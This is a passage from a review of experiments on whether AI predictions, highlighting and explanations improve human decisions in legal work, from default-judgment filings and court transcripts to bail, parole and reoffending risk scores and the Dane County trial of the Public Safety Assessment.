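| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
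| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Students with the assistant beat both the unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. That would be complementary performance, but their average lead over the assistant is only about one percentage point and could be due to chance. Copying every recommendation would have produced most of their gain over unaided students. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

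Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that, when checking the last payment date, unaided students wrongly rejected about 42 valid filings and students with the assistant about 23, while missed defects fell only from about 3 to 1. Fewer false alarms mainly benefit the companies that sue. The clearest gain for debtors was in catching requests for more money than the complaint allowed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 such defects, and unaided students caught 11. Eleven cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and students with the assistant caught about 9 of them, compared with about 8 for unaided students.

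The court itself had caught no similar defects in the researchers' sample of 92 requests. It granted them all, including six that the audit found should have failed. The unaided students had a checklist on the screen and more than twice the court's time per case, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages probably helped them. A checklist and a few extra minutes per case might help the court more than the assistant would, but the court lacks that time.

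The design doesn't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations, because one group had neither and the other had both. The second group also had written explanations and two details the AI had identified, the original creditor and the account number. With recommendations alone, the students might have done just as well, or they might have done worse because the quotations may have allowed them to catch the assistant's mistakes. Separating the two effects would require a prediction-only group, with the recommendations but no quotations.

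### A study of judges and a study of lay readers

An earlier Chinese experiment came closer to testing highlighting on court decisions. *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents MSJudge, a model that reads the transcript of a court hearing about a private loan and predicts whether the judge will grant each of the plaintiff's claims. Using the transcript avoids the problem of learning from facts that a judge wrote up later.

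Twelve judges and law students decided claims in 50 real cases. Six read the plain transcripts. The other six saw the words and sentences with the highest attention weights for each claim, and a list of facts that the model predicted the court would find, such as whether a loan existed. The display marked a fact as certain if its predicted probability was above 0.7 and as uncertain if it was between 0.45 and 0.55, to warn users about points likely to be in dispute. After every five cases, all twelve could see the correct answers.

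Ma and colleagues report that the six people with MSJudge worked faster and made better decisions. This is the only result here that seems to contradict the MITRE finding, but it is hard to interpret. They present the results only as curves on a graph, with no statistical test, and each group had only six people. The measure of quality combined accuracy on the claims with accuracy on the underlying facts, and MSJudge had supplied its own predictions of those facts. Someone who copied them could have scored better on quality without deciding the claims any more accurately. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the predicted facts. In the full dataset, courts granted about 75% of claims in full, so participants could also have done fairly well by guessing that every claim was granted in full.

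A more careful experiment tested people with no legal training. For *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reading tool for Chinese court judgments that displays a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning, and a table of which evidence the court accepted. Clicking on an item opens the judgment and highlights the passage that supports it. Sixteen people each read one theft judgment as an ordinary PDF and another with the tool. The researchers varied the order and which judgment appeared in each format.

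Readers finished in 10.4 minutes with the tool and 14.7 with the PDF, which is 29% less time, and reported a much lower workload. Their answers to five questions scored 8.81 out of 10 with the tool and 7.75 without, but this gain could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 2.24. Their ratings of their own understanding of the decision rose more clearly, from 3.95 to 5.45 out of 7. They may have understood more, with five questions being too few to show it, or the tool may have made them feel better informed than they were.

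The researchers checked the tool's statements about both cases against the judgments before the experiment. Like the students in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment, these readers never had to deal with a seriously wrong AI output.

Some of the readers' comments are relevant to any kind of highlighting. One reader said they would definitely go back to the judgment to understand why the court ruled as it did. Another complained that a single link could open several passages and they had to read them all. In a follow-up exercise with a PDF and the chatbot DeepSeek, a reader "did not know what to ask" because they didn't know which points were important.

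### When a mark lets someone check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They propose this as the reason some explanations help and most don't. In their view, whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant to improving decisions, though it may matter to engineers looking for faults in a model.

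Their main example is a maze. If an AI only answers that there is a way through, a person has to either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters for legal reading. Suppose it takes c seconds to answer a question unaided and v seconds to check the AI's answer, and the AI is right with probability a. Someone who checks every answer, and starts again whenever the AI is wrong, needs on average:

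v + (1 − a)c

This is less than c whenever v is less than a × c. If finding a payment date in a 55-page file takes 120 seconds, checking a quoted sentence takes 20, and the AI is right 90% of the time, the average is 20 + 0.1 × 120 = 32 seconds. If a proper check means reading the file as carefully as before, v is also 120 and the average is 132 seconds, which is slower than working without the AI. People under pressure would probably skip the check and accept the answer. (The formula assumes that checking always reveals a mistake, which is optimistic.)

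Fok and Weld compared 29 experimental tasks from earlier research, most of them outside law. They classified the explanations in five tasks as allowing people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published, and whether an explanation allows verification can be a matter of opinion.

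The legal experiments fit the argument only in part:

| Experiment | Reader's task | Can the marked text settle the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | Check filings against legal requirements | Often | Faster and more accurate |
| Norkute and colleagues, attention | Check a summary | Partly | Faster |
| Norkute and colleagues, text overlap | Check a summary | Partly | No faster |
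| Nielsen and colleagues, highlighting alone | Answer questions about a complaint | There was no AI answer to check | Faster, with similar accuracy |
| MITRE | Judge a domain name dispute | No | No demonstrable gain |

The Default Assistant fits best. If it states that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 and quotes the sentence in the complaint with that date, the user can confirm the date in seconds. Worledge and colleagues cite Fok and Weld as a reason for choosing quotations over saliency methods such as LIME. The assistant saved at least 30% of users' time on the four requirements that involve searching several pages for a particular fact. It saved less on the chain of ownership, where users have to reason across documents, and even less on the agreement to the debt, which is easy to find without help.

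Even in these cases, a quotation can prove that a document contains a date but not that a date is missing. To check the assistant's answer that a requirement is not satisfied because the filings contain no evidence, the user has to search the file again. Fok and Weld acknowledge the same limit in the maze example, where one blocked route doesn't prove that there is no other way out.

The two editors' results fit the verification argument less well. Attention highlighting saved time, even though text-overlap highlighting seems made for verification because it marks the sentence a summary apparently came from. The editors said the overlap method often marked the wrong sentence, so they had to check the highlighting as well as the summary. They also had to make sure the summary hadn't left out anything important, which one matching sentence can't show. The paler shades of the attention highlighting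 covered more of the complaint and pointed to details worth adding. The editors' explanations can reconcile these results with the verification argument, but without them it would have been hard to predict from the design which method allowed better checking.

It is often hard to check whether a summary is complete. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a prototype for depositions, which are records of sworn testimony given before trial. The prototype extracts individual facts, matches them with the summary and verifies the citations. A list of these facts could help a lawyer see what a summary omits as well as what it gets wrong.

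Software cannot yet safely replace a person's own checks. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in the citations of legal briefs. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

Fok and Weld's argument doesn't cover Nielsen and colleagues' result, because the students who had only highlighting had no AI answer to verify. Those students saved the most time. Highlighting can evidently guide people through a document, as the MITRE team had hoped, without explaining or supporting any decision.

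### Finding a fact and weighing it

Highlighting can save time when the answer to a question is on the page, because readers know when they have found it. For example, someone looking for the state where a company has an address can stop once they see the address. But someone judging whether a domain name owner acted in bad faith can read every relevant sentence and still be wrong, and they won't find out until the panel decides.

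In the invented complaint, the respondent "offered to sell" a domain name to the trademark owner. A bright highlight makes the offer easy to find, but its importance depends on the rest of the case. If the respondent registered the name a week after the trademark owner launched a product, the offer looks like extortion. If the respondent had run a business under that name for ten years and the trademark owner wrote first to ask for a price, it looks like an ordinary reply. A saliency map might highlight all of these facts, but readers can't tell from colour alone that one fact changes the meaning of another.

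The complaint also gives only one side's account. The sentence about the offer shows that the trademark owner alleges it, but the panel still has to decide whether to believe it. The default judgment study largely avoids this problem because the debtor has not responded, and the reviewer mostly has to confirm that the complaint makes certain statements and that a sworn declaration supports them.

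Saliency scores can even make it harder to weigh evidence, because a reader may take the darkest sentence to be the strongest evidence. The colour only shows how much the sentence contributed to the model's output. In the Thomson Reuters tool, that output was a one-sentence summary of the plaintiff's allegations. A sentence can be essential to such a summary and have no bearing on whether the plaintiff should win.

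In Nielsen and colleagues' experiment, after answering the factual questions, students rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win and explained why. Highlighting made no detectable difference to their ratings. The researchers considered this good news because they were looking for signs that AI help distorted people's judgment. The result is less encouraging for anyone hoping that highlighting improves judgment, but the experiment couldn't have detected an improvement in accuracy because the question had no correct answer.

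The students don't seem to have used the time they saved to think harder about the merits either. Their explanations averaged about 160 characters and were about equally complex with or without highlighting. They had little reason to do more, because everyone received $20 however long they took. A judge might use the saved time to think harder about a difficult case.

The tool in *JudgmentLens* links each piece of evidence to the passage where the court accepted or rejected it. Readers can use it to answer questions like that of one interviewee, who had lost a case and wanted to know why the judge had considered screenshots of money transfers insufficient. They can find the answer without weighing the evidence themselves because the court has already done so and written down its reasons. Someone predicting the outcome of a new complaint has no such passage and has to weigh the evidence.

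The contrast between finding and weighing rests mostly on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. The MITRE participants and the law students read different documents, highlighted by different models trained for different purposes. Nobody has yet given the same people the same highlighted cases and scored them on both finding facts and predicting the court's decision.

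## Laboratory experiments: explained predictions in bail, parole and reoffending judgments

In experiments on bail, parole and reoffending, participants usually see five to seven facts about a defendant, such as age, current charge and number of previous arrests, and predict what that person will do. An explanation can't save them much searching, so these experiments come closer to isolating how people weigh facts. If an explanation helps, it must help participants judge the model's prediction or learn which facts matter.

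### A short list of facts about a person

Most of these experiments use one of two American datasets. The first contains records the US Department of Justice collected on people arrested for felonies between 1990 and 2009. Researchers ask participants whether a defendant released before trial was rearrested or missed court. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the second dataset in 2016 from Broward County, Florida. It covers people assessed with COMPAS, a commercial program that produces risk scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. With this dataset, researchers usually ask whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

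An explanation typically lists or colours the facts that raised or lowered the predicted risk, so it is a saliency map for a table instead of a text. Methods such as LIME and SHAP work on both. The experiments can therefore test whether a map helps people more than the prediction alone, which is also the main question about highlighting in a legal advice tool. Whether highlighting helps people read through a long complaint is beyond what these experiments can test.

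These experiments also involve predicting a person's conduct, whereas legal outcome prediction concerns a court's decision. A lawyer may recognise a highlighted sentence as a legal ground for transferring a domain name, but no rule determines whether a 24-year-old with three arrests will reoffend. Readers also cannot confirm the prediction from the information on the page, as they could confirm a payment date from a quotation. If highlighting does not help in these experiments, that is therefore only moderate evidence that it would not help lawyers reading a case.

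Even the models in the experiments are often wrong, though they perform about as well as real risk assessment tools. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on criminal risk assessment and cite AUC values of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later reoffends or misses court than to one who does neither, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

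### What an explanation adds to a bare prediction

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) ran the simplest full comparison in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They recruited 300 online workers, half to judge COMPAS cases and half to predict from census data whether people had high incomes. Within each half, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule naming facts about the person being judged that were enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the person's other details.

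On the reoffending cases, unaided participants were right 63.7% of the time and the model about 69%. Neither the predictions nor the explanations changed people's accuracy significantly. On the income cases, where the model was right about 84% of the time, the predictions improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. Participants followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but there was no sign that explanations widened this difference.

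Alufaisan and colleagues say their experiment had enough statistical power, but this is doubtful for the reoffending judgments. Unaided scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so with 50 people per group the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Copying the model on every case would have raised the average unaided score by only about 5.5 points.

A larger experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 online participants judge pretrial cases. Each estimated, in steps of 10%, the risk that 40 defendants would be rearrested or miss court. For each answer they received a score based on a standard measure called the Brier score:

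score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicts a 30% chance of violation scores 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if the defendant violates the terms.

Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to six conditions. One group had no AI, and another saw the model's risk score. The other four also saw the score, each with one change. One of these groups received a form with the model's answer already filled in. Another made their own prediction before seeing the score and could then revise it. Another saw a list of the facts that had notably raised or lowered the score, and the last group learned the true outcome after each case.

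People shown the explanation did better than people without AI, but no better than people shown only the score. The group that predicted first and revised afterwards did best, averaging 0.782, compared with 0.774 for the group shown only the score.

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, used the same approach with 559 online participants, who each saw 30 COMPAS cases. The study tested four kinds of explanation. Two were lists of facts ranked by SHAP, one complete and one with only the most influential fact in each direction. The other two were counterfactual explanations, which showed altered versions of the defendant that would have reversed the model's prediction.

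| Condition | Green and Chen, pretrial cases | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | About 0.71 |
| Risk score alone | 0.774 | 0.76 |
| Risk score with explanation | No significant difference from the score alone | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.80 |

The 0.71 is calculated from the performance gains that Ibrahim and colleagues report. None of their four explanations improved on the score alone. The complete SHAP list, which is the most like a saliency map, came closest to matching it.

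No group of participants clearly outperformed a simple rule. About 32% of the defendants in Green and Chen's sample violated the terms of their release, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, higher than the average for participants shown the risk score alone and about the same as the best group. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.75, the same as the unaided participants.

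Ibrahim and colleagues found one result that favours explanations. When the model was wrong, people did better with the more varied of the two counterfactual explanations than with the score alone. But they did no better overall, so they probably did worse when the model was right. They may have become more sceptical of the model without getting better at recognising its errors. The study tested four kinds of explanation and many outcomes, so the result could also be due to chance.

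Participants rated the explanations as moderately useful on average, but those who found them more useful were no more accurate. This is a reason for caution about research with goals other than improving accuracy. For example, in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting reoffending and predicting the type of forest covering an area. They tested whether explanations help people understand a model, notice when it is uncertain and trust it to the right degree, but someone could improve in all three ways without predicting reoffending more accurately.

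### Letting people change the facts

A fixed list of important facts may leave people too passive. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) built an interface that let people change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. They recruited 1,296 online workers for each dataset and divided them equally among six conditions.

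In the simpler version of the help, participants saw the prediction and all seven facts about the defendant, with each fact coloured by whether it pointed towards or away from a violation. The model was linear, meaning it multiplied each fact by a fixed weight and added up the results. The colours came directly from those weights, so any poor results with highlighting are unlikely to be due to the map misrepresenting the model.

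Liu and colleagues trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the dataset, and then tested people on both older and younger defendants. They expected people to be more useful on the younger ones, because the training data included no one that young.

| Cases | People without AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial, ages like those in training | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial, younger defendants | 55.9% | 55.0% |
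| COMPAS, ages like those in training | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| COMPAS, younger defendants | 54.5% | 56.1% |

No form of help significantly changed people's accuracy on either reoffending dataset. For defendants of familiar ages, participants were no more likely to agree with the model when it was right than when it was wrong, so they were not catching its mistakes. People who could change the facts rated the help as more useful, but participants in the interactive conditions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

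Two of the conditions tested whether people learn from explanations. Participants studied up to six explained examples, then judged 20 new cases without help. They did no better than people who had seen only two examples and no AI. Six examples may be too few to learn from, but the result doesn't support the hope that people could quickly learn from a model and then work without it.

In Green and Chen's experiment, people seemed to learn from scores shown without explanations. Those who predicted before seeing each score averaged 0.772 on their first answers, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score. The first group may have learned which facts mattered, or only that most defendants had a fairly low risk.

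Liu and colleagues also ran a third task, in which people read short online biographies and guessed each person's profession. Accuracy did improve in this task when people saw the model's prediction along with highlighting on the ten most important words. But nobody saw the prediction without the highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether the highlighting helped. The model alone was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for unaided people, so agreeing with it more often would have been enough to produce the gain.

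Interviews with 15 people in a pilot study suggest why an accurate map can fail to help. One participant couldn't see why the model treated a violent charge as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release. Another considered a drug charge minor and disagreed with the model's use of it as a sign of a likely violation. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully before trial, but the map's colours couldn't convey such a reason. A participant who overrules the model because its explanation looks wrong may be correcting an error or rejecting a real pattern.

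Using the interactive screen may also have drawn participants' attention to the wrong facts. In the COMPAS task, those who had used it were more likely to name race and sex among the facts that most influenced them, and less likely to name the seriousness of the charge. Race predicted the recorded outcome in this dataset, but a court could not properly rely on race.

### When highlighting the most important fact makes people worse

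*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen even if the algorithm is right about which facts matter. In the model, the algorithm chooses which facts a person will consider. The person then predicts the outcome using their own idea of how much each fact counts.

Let aᵢ be the true weight of fact i and hᵢ the weight the person gives it. If the facts are independent and on a common scale, and the person is right about the average outcome, the average squared error is:

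sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the facts considered + sum of aᵢ² over the facts ignored

Considering a fact therefore helps only if (aᵢ − hᵢ)² is smaller than aᵢ². For a fact that raises the risk, this means giving it less than twice its true weight.

Noti and colleagues use medical tests as their worked example, but they also mention bail as an application. Suppose that three facts about a defendant have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a judge gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. If the judge considers none of them, the error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. Considering only the first fact, the most informative of the three, raises the error to 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. The error is lowest, at 0.0925, when the judge considers only the second and third facts.

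A saliency map would highlight the first fact most strongly. Unlike the algorithm in this model, it would leave the other facts visible, so the result applies only to the extent that readers neglect what isn't highlighted. But if people already overestimate a fact's importance, drawing more attention to it could easily make their predictions worse.

Showing people facts they misjudge can help in the longer run. If the judge learned the true weight of a fact after using it once, considering all three facts would give worse results in the first case but better results overall across three or more cases. This depends on the judge finding out how each case turned out, and courts rarely get such quick feedback about defendants.

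### Fairness and accuracy measured separately

An explanation might make people's decisions fairer without making them more accurate. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) studied how explanations affect people's opinion of a model's fairness. That is a different question, because someone can recognise that a model is unfair and still make biased decisions with it.

Green and Chen found racial bias in how people used the risk score. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people working without it, participants who saw the bare score moved about half of the way towards it for Black defendants, but only 12% of the way for white defendants. Among people who had to make their own prediction first, this gap was 7 percentage points instead of 38. The bias remained among people who saw explanations, who tended to predict higher risk than the score for Black defendants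 and lower risk for white defendants.

In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, participants lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white defendants. One participant wrote that they had assumed the algorithm would contain some racism and had corrected for it. The adjustment was larger when participants saw explanations, but no explanation significantly reduced the racial gap in their false alarms compared with the score alone.

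In the newest experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues tried to make people's decisions fairer by showing them the AI's bias. They asked 48 people in the United States with no special expertise (12 Black women, 12 Black men, 12 white women and 12 white men) to grant or deny parole. Each person decided unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a fairness explanation, in an order that varied between participants.

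The profiles came from COMPAS data and included a name and photograph. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes and balanced the number of people who reoffended, so that real differences between groups would not affect the results. The fairness explanation was a chart showing how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group, with bars for how much each fact contributed to that bias.

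Daish and colleagues simulated the recommendations instead of using a real AI. They set the advice to be right exactly half the time and generated the charts from random numbers. This let them control what participants saw, but it meant that neither the advice nor the charts contained any information about who would reoffend.

Participants were about equally accurate unaided (60.2%), with recommendations (59.4%) and with fairness explanations (59.8%). A decision counted as correct if it denied parole to someone who reoffended or granted it to someone who didn't. Participants who always followed the advice would have scored 50%, so the experiment can't show whether such explanations help people use an accurate model.

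Daish and colleagues do report one improvement in performance. The average share of denials that went to people who reoffended rose from 45% unaided to 63% with fairness explanations. This is hard to square with the unchanged accuracy. Half the candidates in each condition had reoffended, so the correct share of all denials taken together must be:

1/2 + (accuracy − 1/2) / (2 × share of candidates denied)

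At 60% accuracy, that figure is at least 55%, even if participants denied everyone parole. The reported 45% must therefore come from how the researchers averaged individual participants' percentages, which vary erratically when someone denies parole to only two or three people. The apparent improvement may have come from having more decisions to average.

The same problem affects the main finding, that fairness explanations reduced racial and sex bias. The researchers measured each participant's bias as the difference between their results for two groups, ignoring its direction. Chance alone can produce such a difference, which tends to be larger when there are fewer decisions. Participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with recommendations and 32 with fairness explanations. With four Black and four white candidates, changing one decision changes the gap by 25 percentage points.

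The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of the average gap for people with no bias, assuming each decision independently has a 60% chance of being right.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Race gap in accuracy | Sex gap in accuracy | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| Recommendations | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
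| Recommendations and fairness explanations | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

The racial gap in participants' parole denial rates fell in the same way, from 27 to 19 to 14 points. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. The close match with chance is still a strong reason to doubt that the explanations made anyone fairer. Comparing equal numbers of decisions from each condition would be a better test.

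The experiment therefore gives no evidence of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, since accuracy stayed the same and the gain in fairness is doubtful. The drop in usability is clearer. On a standard questionnaire, participants rated the system 76 out of 100 without AI, 73 with recommendations and 65 with fairness explanations. They also misread the charts fairly often, correctly identifying the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

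### Feedback, pay and the accuracy of the model

Some of the differences between these experiments come from their designs. In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, lay participants predicted reoffending with about 63% accuracy from a few facts about each defendant, close to the accuracy of COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that this result probably overstates how well lay people predict, because participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Accuracy was considerably lower in experiments without immediate feedback, which judges don't get either.

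Feedback also affects how much an explanation can help. Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback to everyone, including the unaided group, whose accuracy came within about 5 points of the model's. If feedback added a few points to that group's accuracy, it left less room for predictions or explanations to improve it.

In Green and Chen's experiment, feedback made people's predictions worse. Those who saw the risk score and then the true outcome had an average score of 0.751, no better than people without AI. This is probably because participants had to estimate a probability, but the feedback showed only whether a defendant had violated the terms of release. After the first case, many moved their answers towards 0% or 100%. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, an answer of 30% scores 0.79 on average, while an answer of 0% scores 0.70. Feedback may therefore help people give yes-or-no answers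 but make their risk estimates worse.

Participants had little financial reason to study an explanation carefully. Alufaisan and colleagues paid everyone $4, and the typical participant spent about 18 seconds per case. Green and Chen paid up to 5 cents per case for accuracy, but matching the model's accuracy over 40 cases would have raised the average unaided participant's bonus by only 11 cents, from $1.50 to $1.61.

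The participants were also lay people, mostly recruited online, and were given unusually tidy information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges deal with police reports, victim statements and clinical assessments, much of which may be irrelevant to the risk. Explanations might be more useful in that setting because there is more to ignore. Professional experience could also help a judge recognise a bad explanation, or make the judge more confident in rejecting a good one.

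The gap in accuracy between the person and the model may matter most. Predictions clearly helped on incomes and professions, where the models were much more accurate than people. On yes-or-no reoffending questions, the models were at best 5 to 8 points more accurate, and on younger defendants they were barely more accurate at all. Participants who deferred to the model more often had little to gain, and they were poor at choosing when to defer. Explaining the prediction made no measurable difference, even on the income cases, where the prediction itself was valuable.

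All these explanations were short rules, lists, charts or altered profiles. A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model wrote the explanations for bail, parole or reoffending predictions. Written explanations could give a reason why a violent charge might go with a lower risk, which participants in Liu and colleagues' pilot study lacked. But that reason could be plausible without accurately describing how the model produced the risk score.

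## Studies of working judges: explained advice and risk scores in court

Judges might make better use of an explanation than the online workers in the laboratory experiments did, because they set bail as part of their job and many already work with risk scores. The only study found so far of sitting judges using an explained risk score had eight participants. Much larger studies in real courts tested risk scores without varying any explanation.

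### Eight judges thinking aloud

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) recruited four judges from a Mountain state and four from a Southwestern one. The judges had 3 to 26.5 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). This tool uses a defendant's age, current charge and seven facts about criminal history to score the risks of a new arrest and of missing court, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A locally agreed table turns these results into a recommendation, from release without conditions to detention.

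The researchers added counterfactual explanations, which say how a model's output would change if a fact about the input changed. In the general method, software looks for the altered input x′ that is closest to the real input x but produces a different output y′:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here f is the model and d measures how far apart two inputs are. The PSA has so few inputs that the software could try every combination. The researchers kept the combinations that differed from the defendant's by one fact and led to a different recommendation. Suppose an invented defendant gets recommendation C on a scale from A (least restrictive) to F. The explanation might be that the recommendation would be B with one fewer missed court date, and D with a pending charge at the time of the offence.

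A saliency map doesn't show how close a defendant is to a different recommendation. Yacoby and colleagues thought judges might use this information to decide how far to trust the tool, or to ask about a fact that had made a big difference.

Each judge spent about an hour on Zoom and completed 4.4 cases on average. The researchers based the cases on real records from an Iowa county but invented the names and other personal details. The judges talked through the facts and the recommendation, made a decision, and could change it after seeing the counterfactuals.

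At first the judges took the hypothetical changes for real ones. One judge, shown a version of a defendant with one missed court date instead of two, asked whether that was now the record. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, judges wanted to know what the charge was, although any charge would have had the same effect on the recommendation. They were also confused to see changes that made the recommendation stricter next to changes that made it more lenient, since the two could not both be true of the same person. In a real court, a judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one could jail someone because of it.

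Once the researchers explained that the defendant hadn't changed, the judges ignored the counterfactuals and kept their original decisions. One judge asked the question that became the paper's title, and another became more confident that the original decision was right.

After the first four sessions, the researchers added a live presentation on what the counterfactuals meant and how a judge might use them. Nearly all of the next four judges could explain counterfactuals well. But when they reached the cases, the judges still misread the counterfactuals, and ignored them once they understood what they meant.

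One judge was a partial exception, saying that if one small change moved the recommendation several steps, it would raise doubts about "the underlying math" and might lead to a different decision. The judge could also imagine using the counterfactuals in a hearing, where the lawyers could explain, for example, that a defendant who missed court two years ago had since been through treatment.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training caused the difficulty. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if someone had acted differently. The counterfactuals instead changed the defendant's history, which nobody could alter by the time of the hearing.

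A simpler explanation is that the judges weren't relying much on the recommendation, so they had little use for information about how it might change. Most said they concentrated on the charge and the criminal history, and one claimed never to look at the PSA's recommendations in court. But others said they deferred to the tool when the scores were very high or low, or for consistency. One believed that judges had been asked to follow it, though judges had been told in training only that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. Judges may also underestimate how much a score influences them.

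### What eight sessions can establish

The sessions are good evidence that experienced judges can misread an explanation even after a tutorial and a comprehension test. Hearing them reason aloud also revealed a misunderstanding that would not have been visible in a table of their decisions.

Eight judges are too few to show how common these reactions are. If 31% of all judges would change a decision after seeing counterfactuals, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.69⁸) that none of eight randomly chosen judges would do so. These judges also weren't a random sample, because the researchers found them through direct requests and referrals.

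The procedure may also have discouraged the judges from changing their decisions. They had announced a decision to the researchers before they saw the explanation, and people can be reluctant to reverse themselves. No comparison group saw the explanation from the start. The defendants were partly invented, so there were no real outcomes to check the decisions against, and the study can't show whether ignoring the explanations made the judges less accurate.

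A saliency map probably wouldn't cause the initial confusion, because it highlights facts that are in the file. The judges' later indifference might still occur, because a highlighted sentence also gives information about the model, which a judge concentrating on the defendant may not want.

### Risk scores in real courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. They cite a 2019 analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 observational studies. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

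Courts often adopt a risk score as part of a wider reform, which makes the score's own effect hard to isolate. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that more defendants were released before trial after such a reform, with no evidence of a change in court attendance or new charges. But most of the changes in release conditions came before the assessment report was ready. The score itself could therefore have had only a small effect on judges, although a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it appear responsible.

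Studies of overrides help explain why judges depart from the advice. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. A defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. The tool's influence fell over time, which suggests that judges were not becoming too dependent on it.

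Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that a minority of the 62 judges they studied outperformed an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict risk.

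A saliency map of the algorithm's inputs couldn't have supplied the extra facts that seem to have helped the better judges. It might have shown that the algorithm hadn't used those facts, but a plain list of the inputs, without importance scores, would have shown that just as well.

### The randomised study in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, hosted the first randomised field trial of algorithmic risk scores in judicial decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court provided the PSA report in a randomly chosen half of first hearings after arrest. The main decision was whether to release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail.

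The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's 2024 preprint.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
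| Signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
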